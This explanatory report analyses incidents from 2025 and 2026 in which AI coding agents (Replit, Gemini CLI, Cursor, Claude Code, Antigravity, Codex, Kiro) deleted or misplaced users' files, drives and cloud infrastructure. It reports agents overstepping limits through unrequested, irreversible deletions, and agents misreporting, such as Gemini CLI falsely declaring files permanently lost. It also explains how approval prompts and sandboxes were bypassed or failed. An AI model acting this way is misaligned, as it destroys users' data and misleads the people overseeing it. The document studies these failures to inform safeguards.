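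Changes to table structure reach production only when the user publishes a new version. A fixed program from the Drizzle project, not the language model, compares the two databases and determines what to change. Replit flags any change that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a converted copy of production, and applies the changes after the user approves them. The user can take as long as they want to decide, but they have to understand the question. For example, if they rename a table and don't confirm the rename when Replit asks, the live table's data is lost.

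The protection also begins only when the user publishes the app, because that is when Replit creates the production database. Until then, the real records are in the development database, where the agent can delete them. Lemkin's article claims that the new system would have prevented the deletion "entirely", which is true only if his contacts belonged to a published app. If a user connects an outside database and stores its login in the project, the agent can also delete live data there, provided it can use the login and the login allows writing.

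Replit released the planning mode as Plan Mode, which lets the user and the agent discuss work without changing the code. Lemkin doubts that it amounts to a true freeze. It would probably have been enough for a user who wanted to leave a project untouched overnight, as long as the software withholds the agent's editing tools and the user remembers to turn the mode on. It doesn't help someone who wants the agent to keep working on one part of an app while the rest stays frozen.

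Undoing a mistake also takes more care now. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, an ordinary rollback does not change the production database, so the user must restore it separately.

Some older apps kept sharing databases after the change. Under the previous system, a user who copied an app also copied its database address, so the original, the copy and the published versions of both used one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

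## An agent that moved files into a folder that did not exist (Gemini CLI, July 2025)

On 21 July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, emptied a folder on the Windows computer of Anuraag Gupta, a product manager. The date comes from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Gupta had asked the agent to rename a folder and move the files in it. Afterwards, it told him that it had lost the files for good. He published an explanation that Windows had overwritten them one after another, but later found them at the top level of his C: drive.

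In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor gave 883 images the same name, so they overwrote one another and only one survived. This probably did not happen to Gupta's files.

### From the request to the empty folder

Gupta's post, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, led to a long discussion on the forum Hacker News, which frontpage reproduces. He was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code and had made a test folder called `claude-code-experiments`. He told Gemini CLI to "rename the folder you are in" to `AI CLI experiments` and to move the existing files to `anuraag_xyz project`.

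The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), it proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files. It issued two commands:

`mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The first command creates a folder. The two dots stand for the folder one level up, apparently the desktop here, so the new folder should have appeared beside the test folder. WinBuzzer says Gupta wanted the new folder inside the renamed one, and his sentence allows either reading. The asterisk in the second command matches every file in the current folder but not its subfolders. The agent found the subfolders still there and moved them separately, which left the test folder empty.

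Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its work, but the undo failed. Slashdot's summary of a Mashable report mentions several unsuccessful searches. The agent then wrote that it had failed "completely and catastrophically" and called the failure "irreversible".

In the same reply, the agent wrote that its commands had sent the files to "an unknown location" and that it could not search outside the project folder. It therefore had no grounds for concluding that the files were gone from the whole disk. The sensible next step was for Gupta to search the disk himself.

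### How successive overwriting destroys files

According to Gupta, `mkdir` failed, but the agent overlooked the failure and moved the files to a folder that did not exist. tldr's *move*, a short reference to the Windows `move` command, confirms that if the destination is not an existing folder, the command renames what it moves, using the last part of the path as the new name.

Suppose the test folder held three files, and the agent moved them one at a time, with nothing asking for confirmation:

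| File moved | What happens | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | Windows renames it `anuraag_xyz project` | The notes, under the wrong name |
| `budget.xlsx` | It takes the same name and replaces the notes | The budget |
| `photo.jpg` | It takes the same name and replaces the budget | The photo |

Each move after the first destroys the previously moved file, so moving *n* files this way loses *n* − 1 of them. The remaining file is easy to miss because it no longer has its file extension.

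Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line, that he had produced the analysis with the help of AI, and that he wanted experts to check it. WinBuzzer nonetheless reported the overwriting as fact. LatestLY called him a software developer, although he had said he was a curious product manager and not a developer.

### Why Windows would probably have stopped first

The agent used a single command with an asterisk to move several files at once, and `move` has a separate rule for that case. According to Windows' own help text, reproduced by Essential Books, a user can give a new file name only when moving one file. Two commenters on frontpage reported that a command like Gupta's, aimed at a missing folder, stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". A third said that Windows creates the missing folder instead. These accounts conflict, but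 neither outcome would destroy any files.

A second obstacle is that `move` asks for confirmation before it overwrites a file, unless the command runs from a batch script (a file containing a list of commands) or the user has turned the prompt off, according to Microsoft's documentation. Gemini CLI at the time ran commands in the older Windows command line through `cmd.exe /c`, according to Gemini CLI's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*. Microsoft's wording does not make clear whether a command passed this way counts as part of a script. If it does, a series of single-file moves could have overwritten files without asking for confirmation, but a move that used the asterisk should have produced the error first.

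The agent's commands might instead have run in PowerShell, another Windows command line, where `move` is a different program. Gupta had attached a record of what he called his PowerShell conversation to a bug report on the Gemini CLI project. In Microsoft's example of moving several files to a missing folder in PowerShell, the first file takes the folder's name, and an error then reports that a file of that name already exists. That would leave one misnamed file and all the others untouched. But PowerShell probably did not run the agent's commands, because Gemini CLI was then using `cmd.exe`. A proposed change to the program, kaluchi's *fix(core): prefer pwsh.exe over Windows PowerShell 5.1 (#25859)* (2026), shows that it had switched to PowerShell by April 2026.

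Gupta's empty folder is evidence against his explanation. If `mkdir` had failed, the `move` command should have left all or nearly all the files in place. They were gone, which suggests that they went into a real folder. A commenter who went through the published output also looked for the single file that overwriting should have left on the desktop, but did not find it.

The last comment in the thread largely answers the question by quoting a later reply from Gupta on his own bug report, number 4586. He apologised and said he had found the files "in the C:\ root" after a deeper search. He blamed the agent's replies, and the later "analysis" by Gemini and Claude, for misleading him. The quotation is second-hand, but files ending up in the root would explain the empty folder much better than overwriting would.

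The public catalogues do not yet include the correction. The AI Incident Database still describes the files as permanently deleted, and the OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) lists irreversible data loss. The OECD's entry on Lemkin's database contains the same error.

### How the files may have reached the C: drive

One commenter guessed that `mkdir` had worked but that the two dots referred to an unexpected location. A fault in the handling of quotation marks could have caused this.

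Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, software for running JavaScript programs outside a browser. Node.js can put a backslash in front of each quotation mark in a command before handing it to `cmd.exe`, which does not understand that notation and misreads the path. Copilot's *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect" on CMD/Terminal* (2026) describes this fault in an unrelated program. If the same thing happened here, the agent's first command would have reached Windows as:

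`mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"`

On Windows, a path that begins with a backslash starts at the top of the drive. There is nothing above the top, so the two dots have no effect, and the command creates `C:\anuraag_xyz project`. For the same reason, the `move` command would put the files in that folder. Both commands would succeed in the wrong place, so neither would produce an error.

Nobody has confirmed this as the cause, and it does not by itself explain why the agent failed to move the files back. But a similar fault appears in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, where Cursor mentions in its reply that certain quotation marks can turn a folder's path into the top of the drive. This is far more dangerous when the command deletes files than when it moves them.

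### The commands Gupta could have refused

According to its documentation, Gemini CLI shows an approval prompt by default for any shell command or file change, so Gupta should have seen prompts for the new folder, the files and the subfolders. It is unclear whether he answered each prompt or had turned some of them off.

| Command | Why a user would accept it | What could have revealed the problem |
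|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` | It creates an empty folder | Someone who expected a subfolder might have questioned the two dots |
| `move` with an asterisk | It moves the files, as requested | The new folder was not on the desktop |
| Separate moves of the subfolders | They finish the job | The new folder was still not on the desktop |

None of these commands deletes anything, so a wary user had no obvious reason to refuse them, and a program that looks for deletion commands would probably not have flagged them. The second command would have done what Gupta wanted if the folder had been where the agent assumed, and nothing in the prompt showed that it was missing. To refuse the command for that reason, he would have had to check the desktop.

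The user could have checked whether the folder existed in about ten seconds, and the prompt would have stayed open while he did, but he had no reason to look. On Windows, `mkdir` prints nothing when it succeeds, so a user would expect no message after the first command.

Stopping the agent late would not have lost him his files either, because a file moved to the wrong folder still exists, and anyone who knew where the files were could have moved them back. He could have lost them afterwards if he had acted on the agent's statement that they were gone, for example by reinstalling Windows.

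Several commenters thought Gupta should have taken more precautions. One pointed out that such agents are meant to stay inside the project folder, and his request reached outside it. Another asked why he had not used Gemini CLI's optional sandbox. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the project folder would have blocked both the attempt to create the new folder and the moves, because the agent was moving the files out of the project folder. A third commenter, who mistakenly said the agent had deleted the files inside the project folder, replied that a sandbox would have made no difference.

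### Reading the disk after every write

Gupta proposed what WinBuzzer calls a "read-after-write" check. After each command that changes something, the agent runs another to check the result, and it continues only if the result is what it expected. Here, the agent would have tried to create the folder and then listed the desktop's contents. The new folder would have been missing from the list, and the agent could have stopped before moving any files.

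One commenter considered Gupta's remedy unnecessary because `mkdir` reports an error if it fails. Another noted that programs normally just check whether the number a command returns when it finishes is zero, which means success. Either method would have caught the failure Gupta described, but not a `mkdir` that succeeded in the wrong place, because Windows would report success. His remedy therefore suits what probably happened better than it suits his own explanation.

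If quotation marks sent the folder to the C: drive, checking with `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` might list the folder there and wrongly suggest that it was on the desktop. The command `dir ..` avoids this problem because it has no quotation marks and lists the desktop. Running it before and after `mkdir` and comparing the results would be safer still.

If the agent checked every change this way, a job with 50 changes would need up to 50 more commands. These wouldn't necessarily interrupt the user that many times, because Gemini CLI may let operations that only read files run without approval.

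A read-after-write check prevents a loss only if it runs before the destructive step. The agent could have checked that the folder existed right after running `mkdir`, while it could still avoid moving the files, but a check made after one file had overwritten another could only detect the loss.

### The rename that overwrote 883 files

In 2026 a Cursor user on a Mac lost files in the way Gupta had described. The user's report, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, describes a folder containing about 883 images whose names began with `ToBeNamed_` and about 250 other files. The user asked the agent to rename the images, keeping each one's number, and to leave the other files alone.

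The agent wrote a loop, a short script that repeats the same steps for every file. For each image, the script was supposed to take the number from the old name, put it in the new one, and rename the file with `mv`, the Unix command for moving and renaming files.

Macs come with more than one shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The agent wrote its script for a shell called bash, which stores text picked out of a name in a variable called `BASH_REMATCH`. The script ran in zsh, the usual shell on a Mac, which normally stores such text under a different name. `BASH_REMATCH` was therefore empty. With invented names, the result looks like this:

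| Old name | Intended new name | Actual new name |
|---|---|---|
| `ToBeNamed_0001.jpg` | `garden_0001.jpg` | `garden_.jpg` |
| `ToBeNamed_0002.jpg` | `garden_0002.jpg` | `garden_.jpg` |
| `ToBeNamed_0003.jpg` | `garden_0003.jpg` | `garden_.jpg` |

On a Mac, `mv` normally replaces an existing file without prompting for confirmation. Each rename therefore overwrote the previous image, until one file of about 50 KB remained and about 882 were gone. The agent had selected the right files and left the other 250 alone, as instructed, but it got the new names wrong.

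The user complained that the agent had not compared the number of files before and after. That comparison would have revealed the loss but not prevented it. The agent had issued the whole loop as one command, so it received no output to check until the loop had finished. In Gupta's case, the agent used separate commands to try to create the folder and to move the files, so it could have checked for the folder before moving anything.

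The report gives no duration, but renaming a file on a local disk takes a few milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds each, 883 renames take about 4.4 seconds. The attentive user in the earlier example, who needed 10 seconds to stop a command, would have saved nothing. A user who stopped the loop after 2 seconds would have been 400 renames in, with 399 images lost and 483 still under their old names.

The report does not establish whether the agent asked for approval before running the script. Seeing the script in an approval prompt would have helped only a user who knew that `BASH_REMATCH` is a bash variable and that the agent was using zsh, which many people who can read a simple shell command do not know.

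Cursor's reply recommended a dry run, in which the script prints each command instead of running it. Here it would have printed 883 lines ending in the same file name. Someone who knew nothing about shells could have seen that this was wrong while the images were still intact.

The `mv` command has an option, `-n` on a Mac, that would have protected the images even with nobody watching. It stops `mv` from replacing an existing file, so the first image would have received the wrong name and the other 882 would have kept their old ones.

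The user looked for a local snapshot to restore from and found none. Cursor suggested checking cloud storage and the camera or memory card the pictures came from, and trying recovery software if those failed. When one file replaces another in this way, the old contents can stay on the disk until the computer reuses the space, so Cursor rated the odds of recovery as medium and advised the user to stop writing to the disk.

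For future jobs, Cursor recommended copying the folder first and reviewing any bulk rename before it runs. It also suggested its Plan mode, but warned that only instructions to the model restrict shell commands in that mode, so the user still has to read the commands.

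## Command-line agents that erased home directories and drives (2025 and 2026)

Gupta's agent put his files in the wrong place without deleting any, but in late 2025 two people reported that agents had deleted theirs. On 27 November, Google's code editor Antigravity emptied a photographer's D: drive, and in early December Claude Code deleted the home directory of a Mac. Both users had asked for a small clean-up, and both agents ran an ordinary delete command on the wrong folder. More reports followed in 2026, including one from a Cursor user that contains enough of the program's records to show how misplaced quotation marks can turn the path of one empty folder into the path of a whole drive.

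### What a forced, recursive delete does

On a Mac or Linux computer, the command for deleting folders and their contents is `rm -rf`. Plain `rm` deletes only files. The `r`, for recursive, extends it to folders and everything inside them, and the `f`, for force, turns off confirmation questions. The Windows equivalent is `rmdir /s /q`. Plain `rmdir` deletes only empty folders. The `/s` extends it to folders with contents, and the `/q`, for quiet, turns off the confirmation question that `/s` normally triggers.

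`rm` and `rmdir` remove a file's entry from the disk without first moving the file to the Recycle Bin or the Mac's Trash. Files deleted with the mouse go there and stay until the user empties it. In the Antigravity case, the agent told its user that the files had bypassed the bin because of `/q`, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire HDD without permission in catastrophic failure*. That explanation is wrong, because `rmdir` bypasses the bin with or without `/q`.

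Recovery programs are less likely to succeed on a solid-state drive (SSD), because the operating system normally sends the drive a list of free blocks, which the drive may erase soon afterwards.

### The tilde that named a home directory (Claude Code, December 2025)

On 8 December 2025 a Reddit user called LovesWorkin posted that Claude Code had deleted the home directory of a Mac. The fullest account is Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, which is also an advertisement for Docker's sandboxes. LovesWorkin had asked the agent to clean up packages in an old project. Claude later read the log and picked out the fatal line, in a reply that Willison (2025) quotes:

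`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The command lists three project folders to delete, followed by the home directory. When a word in a command begins with `~/`, the shell replaces the tilde with the path of the user's home directory before it starts `rm`. Running `rm -rf ~` would have done the same damage, although Docker blames the trailing slash in its article.

Small differences around the tilde change the target completely. Suppose a user called sam runs `rm -rf` with each of these:

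| Typed after `rm -rf` | What `rm` receives | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| `~/plan` | `/Users/sam/plan` | One folder in the home directory |
| `~/ plan` | `/Users/sam/` and `plan` | The home directory, then a folder in the project |
| `~/` | `/Users/sam/` | The home directory |
| `"~"` | `~` | A folder whose name is a tilde |

ShellCheck's *SC2088*, part of the manual for a shell script checker, states that a tilde inside quotation marks does not expand, which explains the last row. In November 2025, according to Docker, another Claude Code user's agent tried to remove a folder named `~`, which it had created by mistake, by running `rm -rf ~`. Because the tilde was unquoted, the shell replaced it with the path of the home directory. Either `rm -rf "~"` or `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the right folder.

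Nobody knows why the model added `~/` to LovesWorkin's command. Docker suggests it may have treated the home directory as part of the clean-up, or copied a pattern from its training data. A longer path starting with `~/` would also look like this if its ending had been lost.

LovesWorkin lost documents, application data and the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Without its saved login, Claude Code could no longer connect to Anthropic. Docker reports that nothing was recoverable, because the SSD had already cleared the freed blocks. The post's title says the agent "Wiped my whole mac", which somewhat overstates the damage, since the operating system is outside the home directory.

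macOS also protects some files within that directory. In fegome90-cmd, in *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a Cursor user describes a similar loss from August 2025. The agent ran `rm -rf ~` while helping to fix a web demo, and macOS blocked some of the deletions. The user still lost personal documents and had no backup.

Docker attributes LovesWorkin's loss to `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, the option that starts Claude Code in its bypass setting. Commenters in the Hacker News thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory Wiped my whole Mac* assumed the same. One of them did not believe the story because they found it odd that someone able to read an agent's logs had neither a sandbox nor backups. Walker, a developer, says the command could also have run without a prompt if the user had already given `rm` standing approval.

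A prompt would have helped here more than in most of the Windows cases below, because the mistake is visible in the command to anyone who knows what `~/` means and reads to the end of the line. Walker found the first half of the command unremarkable and the mistake "pretty obvious" from the full command, but expected to miss the same mistake in a longer script.

Docker writes that the files were gone "within seconds" but cites no log. The time depends mostly on how many files there were. At an assumed 5,000 deletions a second, deleting a home directory with 300,000 files would take a minute, and a user who stopped the command after 10 seconds would keep about 250,000 of them. But `rm -rf` prints nothing while it succeeds, so a user who missed the tilde would get no further warning.

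The shell variable `$HOME` also refers to the home directory. In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer asked OpenAI's Codex to do a clean-up. A helper agent filled in `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf` on his real home directory, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Shumer stopped it after it had deleted most of his files.

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who had investigated a handful of such reports, said the model typically tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). This can happen, for example, when the agent changes `$HOME` in one command and deletes the directory it points to in the next. If the second command runs in a new shell, `$HOME` is back to its normal value.

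### An empty D: drive (Antigravity, November 2025)

Google launched Antigravity on 18 November 2025 and advertised it to professional developers and hobbyists. Nine days later, one user, a photographer and graphic designer from Greece, lost his drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) is based partly on correspondence with him and calls him Tassos M. at his request. He knew a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript. He was making a program that would let photographers rate their pictures and then sort them into folders by rating.

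Tassos needed to clear the program's cache of temporary files before restarting its server. He asked the agent to handle this, according to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*. He then found the whole D: drive empty. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which targets the top level of the drive and everything below it.

Tassos did not get to review the command because he had turned on Turbo mode, Antigravity's name for auto-run. If the agent wrote `d:\` itself, an approval prompt would have shown the error fairly clearly, though Tassos might not have known what `/s` does. But the agent told him that the command had been "critically mishandled by the system", which suggests that the agent wrote a correct path and it changed before reaching Windows. The press reports quote this explanation but not a log of the command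 at each stage, so they do not establish where the error occurred.

Missing quotation marks around a folder name with a space in it, often suspected in such cases, would not be enough to erase the whole drive. Windows would read `rmdir /s /q d:\photo app\cache` as two targets, `d:\photo` and `app\cache`, so the command could delete a folder called `photo` but not the rest of the drive.

None of the reports gives the command's running time, but Tassos discovered the loss after it had finished. The recovery program Recuva could not restore his images and videos. Windows Central concludes that the drive's contents are gone forever, but according to The Register, Tassos had copies of most of them on another drive. Some readers of Tom's Hardware suspected a hoax. Tassos had published an 11-minute video showing the damage and the agent's replies, which makes a hoax less likely but doesn't rule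 it out.

### The backslash that became a whole drive (Cursor, June 2026)

On the evening of 15 June 2026, a Cursor user asked the agent to move a project folder from the Windows desktop to the D: drive. The agent moved the folder and then, without being asked, tried to delete the empty folder left on the desktop. Instead, it deleted about 200 GB from the C: drive. The user's report, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, says free space fell from about 400 GB to 200 GB. Deleting files raises free space, so these figures are presumably for used space.

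This is the best-logged deletion of its kind. Cursor's own data folder survived, and the user copied it before reinstalling Windows. Its database held the exact command, the output and a record of the user's approvals. With a shorter, invented folder name, the command began:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\sam\Desktop\old\""`

Here `cmd /c` starts the older Windows command line and gives it the rest of the text as an instruction. The outer quotation marks were supposed to enclose that instruction, and the inner pair the path. The agent put a backslash before each inner mark so that the mark would not end the outer quotation. Many programming languages use this convention, but PowerShell does not.

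PowerShell was almost certainly the first program to read the line, since the agent had joined a second command to it with a semicolon, which works in PowerShell and not in `cmd`. To PowerShell, a backslash is an ordinary character, so the text that opens at the first quotation mark ends at the second. Under these rules, the command would break up as follows:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| First piece | `rmdir /s /q \` |
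| Second piece | `c:\Users\sam\Desktop\old\` |
| What `cmd` runs | `rmdir /s /q \ c:\Users\sam\Desktop\old\` |

`rmdir` now has two targets. The first is the backslash that the agent added to escape a quotation mark, which `rmdir` reads as the top of the current drive. The second is the empty folder.

The saved output fits this reconstruction. It contains about 95 KB of "Access denied" messages, one for each file `rmdir` could not delete. In the sample the user published, the paths begin with `\PROGRA~1\` and have no drive letter, as expected if `rmdir` started from a lone backslash rather than `C:\`. Cursor's staff confirmed that nested quotation marks of this kind can make the command delete the wrong folder on Windows.

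Later that month, the same fault deleted games and other files from the D: drive of another Cursor user, who had asked to remove a single add-on folder. An Antigravity user lost most of a C: drive on 21 July. In that user's report, *CRITICAL BUG*, the agent gives its command as `rmdir /s /q \`, with the same single backslash. On Linux, a quoting error in July 2026 emptied a variable, so `rm -rf` targeted the root directory, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*.

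The agent in the June case did not need a forced, recursive delete. The desktop folder was empty, and plain `rmdir` removes empty folders. If the same quoting error had pointed plain `rmdir` at the top of the drive, the command would have failed because the drive was not empty.

### An approval that covered one file but not the drive

One step before the command that erased the drive, Cursor's agent had deleted a single file with a separate tool, `delete_file`. The database records the user's decision on that deletion as "accepted". It records no decision for the three shell commands around the loss of the drive, including the `rmdir`. The user had auto-run on, so these commands probably ran without a prompt.

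Cursor's approval check evidently applies to the `delete_file` tool rather than to all deletions, so an agent that deletes a file through the shell may not trigger it. The shell can also do more damage, since one line can delete a whole drive. Cursor's list of files deleted by AI covers only `delete_file` calls inside projects under version control. The user found no record of the incident there, and Cursor's staff agreed that the list omits shell deletions.

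The user might have had a long time to intervene. Cursor recorded the command at 21:56, and its main log has entries at 22:09:30 and 22:18:06 showing that a folder it was watching had been deleted. These entries came about 13 and 22 minutes after the command, although the report treats their times as matching it. The deletion was most likely still running. If it removed the 200 GB at a steady pace over 22 minutes, a user who stopped it after one minute would have lost about 9 GB.

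The user noticed the damage at around 23:00, an hour after the command started. By then the agent had written in its reasoning that `rmdir` had deleted the root of C: because of a quotation problem, and that the move had succeeded. The user found this entry only days later, while using another AI model to search the backup.

### A cleanup that lasted 14 seconds (Codex)

A post on OpenAI's own forum shows how little a user may see of a deletion. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user had Codex delete a small test folder named `qa,comma`. The agent wrote:

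`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""`

The command passed through PowerShell to `cmd`, as in the Cursor case, and contained the same backslashes. It ran for about 14 seconds before Codex reported a timeout. The project folder still existed, but almost everything in it was gone. Deleting a small folder should take a fraction of a second, so the user inferred that `rmdir` had been deleting a much larger one.

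The user suspects that the folder name was lost and `rmdir` defaulted to the current folder. PowerShell's rules suggest that the target was instead the root of E:, the drive that held the project. Codex's default sandbox could then have limited the damage to the project folder, but this is conjecture because the report does not mention the sandbox or approval settings in force.

The deletion took 14 seconds, longer than the 10-second response time assumed earlier. If files disappeared at a steady rate, a user who began to respond as soon as the command appeared could have saved a little over a quarter of them. But the command looked correct, and a user who became suspicious only after 5 seconds and then took 10 more to respond would have been a second too late.

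### What a person at the screen could have noticed

| Case | Did the user see the command first? | Could its text reveal the error? | Was there time to cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, D: drive, November 2025 | No, Turbo mode was on | Yes, if the agent wrote `d:\` | Unknown |
| Claude Code, home directory, December 2025 | Probably not | Yes, to a reader who knows `~/` | Perhaps seconds, perhaps a minute |
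| Cursor, C: drive, June 2026 | Probably not, auto-run was on | Only to an expert in Windows quoting | Probably more than 10 minutes |
| Codex, project folder | Unknown | Only to an expert in Windows quoting | About 14 seconds |
| Antigravity, C: drive, July 2026 | Unclear | Yes, if a prompt showed the lone `\` | Unknown; the computer froze during the deletion |

The July Antigravity report is unclear because its author gives two accounts. In the first post, the command ran silently, with no confirmation. In a later one, the agent frequently asked for permission, and the user had learned to keep granting it. The author also wrote at first that decades of files were unrecoverable, then reported restoring most of them from the cloud.

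Reading a command before approving it does not help much when the error is in its quotation marks. In the thread on the second Cursor case, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, the user urged others to review commands before approving them. Another participant objected that this works only for someone who can interpret the line exactly as `cmd.exe` would, "which nobody does mid-task". Cursor's staff agreed. In the June case, the agent had also described the command reassuringly as "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd".

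The first sign that such a command has gone wrong is often an error message, because `rm -rf` and `rmdir /s /q` report only the files they fail to delete. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a user whose Codex agent was supposed to remove unnecessary files from a project. The user realised that it was deleting the C: drive when "permission denied" messages appeared, and lost about 700 GB. Such messages may appear late, because the command can delete many unprotected files before it reaches one that Windows protects.

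### The vendors' replies and the users' responsibility

Google told The Register that it was "actively investigating" Tassos's case. OpenAI's forum staff reported the 14-second deletion to the relevant team. Cursor said the fault was a known issue and would not give a date for a fix. Meanwhile, its staff recommended an approval prompt before every shell command and a setting called File-Deletion Protection. They admitted that the setting mainly catches `rm`, so it would probably have missed the `rmdir` that deleted the user's drive.

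Many other users blamed the people who had lost their files. One person replied to the July Antigravity report, "a program is a program, it does what you tell it to do". Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that Claude Code's bypass option has the word "dangerously" in its name. Anthropic now asks users to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks, in a dialog that appears the first time they start an interactive session with the bypass setting enabled.

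This argument is reasonable for experienced users who knowingly turned the prompts off. Two such users in the Hacker News thread said they expected to lose something eventually and did not plan to complain. The argument is less fair to Tassos, a casual programmer using a product that Google advertised to hobbyists. In Reddit replies reported by Windows Central, he said Antigravity's setup had never suggested a backup or a container. He accepted some of the blame but put the rest on Google, for a system with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands".

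The argument also doesn't cover every deletion. Docker describes an October 2025 report by the developer Mike Wolak, who had not used the bypass option. Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the top of his Linux system and deleted every file he owned. Docker's wording implies that Wolak approved the command before the shell expanded it into something destructive. In the Windows cases, too, the program did something that the user had not asked for and that even the agent had apparently not intended. Approving a command hardly makes a user responsible for it if the computer interprets the text differently than the user does.

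Requiring users to approve every command also has drawbacks. One Hacker News commenter called these tools "honestly unusable" without auto-run. A participant in the Cursor thread warned that people who are prompted for every harmless command will confirm the dangerous one out of habit, and proposed prompting only for forced or recursive deletions. Cursor's staff called that proposal the right direction.

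The critics have a stronger case when they object to where people ran the agents. Several recommended a container or a virtual machine, and one suggested a separate user account with no administrator rights. Either approach would have kept the command from reaching LovesWorkin's personal files, even if nobody had noticed the tilde. Setting this up takes some technical skill, though, and a company that sells an agent to beginners is better placed to do it than its customers are.

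OpenAI came closest to accepting this after the `$HOME` deletions. Sottiaux noted that they mostly happened with full access on and both the sandbox and automatic review off. But according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, he wrote that this was "not how we want the system to behave", even for users who had chosen those settings. He promised further safeguards in the software around the model.

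Claude Code's current check for critical locations should recognise the command that deleted LovesWorkin's home directory. Anthropic has since added a variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that turns off that check's prompt in the bypass setting.

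## Agents that deleted cloud infrastructure (Amazon, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS)

Between December 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted cloud infrastructure in at least three cases. Cloud infrastructure means the servers, disks and databases that a customer rents from a provider and controls over the internet. An agent running on a laptop can delete a company's whole online service if the laptop holds the passwords to it. Amazon's agent, Kiro, reportedly deleted the environment behind a tool for tracking cloud bills, and the tool was down for 13 hours. Claude Code deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online teaching community. A Cursor agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder said the deletion took nine seconds.

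Nine seconds is too short for most people to react. At DataTalks.Club, however, the founder saw the agent announce the destructive command and let it go ahead.

### How one request can remove a database and its backups

To delete a rented database, the customer's software sends a short request through the provider's API, the interface that lets other programs use its services. The request specifies an operation and a target and includes proof of identity, often an access token (a secret string that lets whoever holds it act on the account). The provider checks the proof and then deletes the database on its own machines.

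*DeleteDBInstance*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, documents one such request. It deletes a DB instance, which is a database that AWS runs for a customer. The one-line sample request contains the operation, the name of the database, and `SkipFinalSnapshot=true`, which tells AWS not to save a last copy. AWS also deletes the automated backups unless the sender asks to keep them, but it keeps snapshots that the customer made manually.

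AWS charges for any backups it keeps, so deleting them along with the database by default saves the customer money. This suits someone clearing away an old test database, but someone who deletes the wrong database loses its backups too.

Deleting an AWS database instance "can't be canceled or reverted after it begins". According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, the deletion may take a while, and the database has the status "deleting" until it finishes. A person could watch that status for minutes without being able to stop the deletion, because it becomes irreversible when AWS accepts the request.

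Whether the deletion of a whole environment can be stopped partway through depends on the tool. AWS's CloudFormation manages a group of resources, called a stack, as one unit. According to AWS's *Delete a stack from the CloudFormation console*, deleting a stack deletes everything in it except resources the customer has marked to keep, and nobody can stop the deletion once it has begun. Terraform, a program that does a similar job, runs on the customer's own computer and sends the provider separate requests for separate resources, so interrupting it can save whatever it has not yet asked the provider to delete.

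AWS builds in pauses before deletion mainly for people using its website. They have to type "delete me" before deleting a database, but a program using the API does not. Databases created on the website also start with deletion protection, which blocks deletion until someone turns it off. An agent with enough permissions can turn it off with one extra API request.

### A 13-hour outage at Amazon (December 2025)

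In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, failed in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the paper that engineers had let Kiro, the coding agent AWS launched in July 2025, make changes. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

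When software can rebuild infrastructure from a written description, engineers often repair it by deleting and recreating it. This can be quicker than finding the fault, but the service does not exist until it is recreated. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of Amazon's response, describes the action as a CloudFormation teardown and replacement. Neither the Financial Times nor Amazon gives this detail. If it is right, the engineers could not have stopped the deletion once it started.

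The service was unavailable for 13 hours, most of which was presumably spent rebuilding it. Nobody has published how long the deletion took or how long Kiro's plan was displayed before Kiro carried it out.

Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report, attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that AWS grants to a person or program). Amazon also said that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

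The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's rebuttal suggests. The newspaper's sources describe how the agent came to delete the environment, and Amazon describes why the system allowed it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that in this case an AI agent made it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools, but it gave no figures to verify this.

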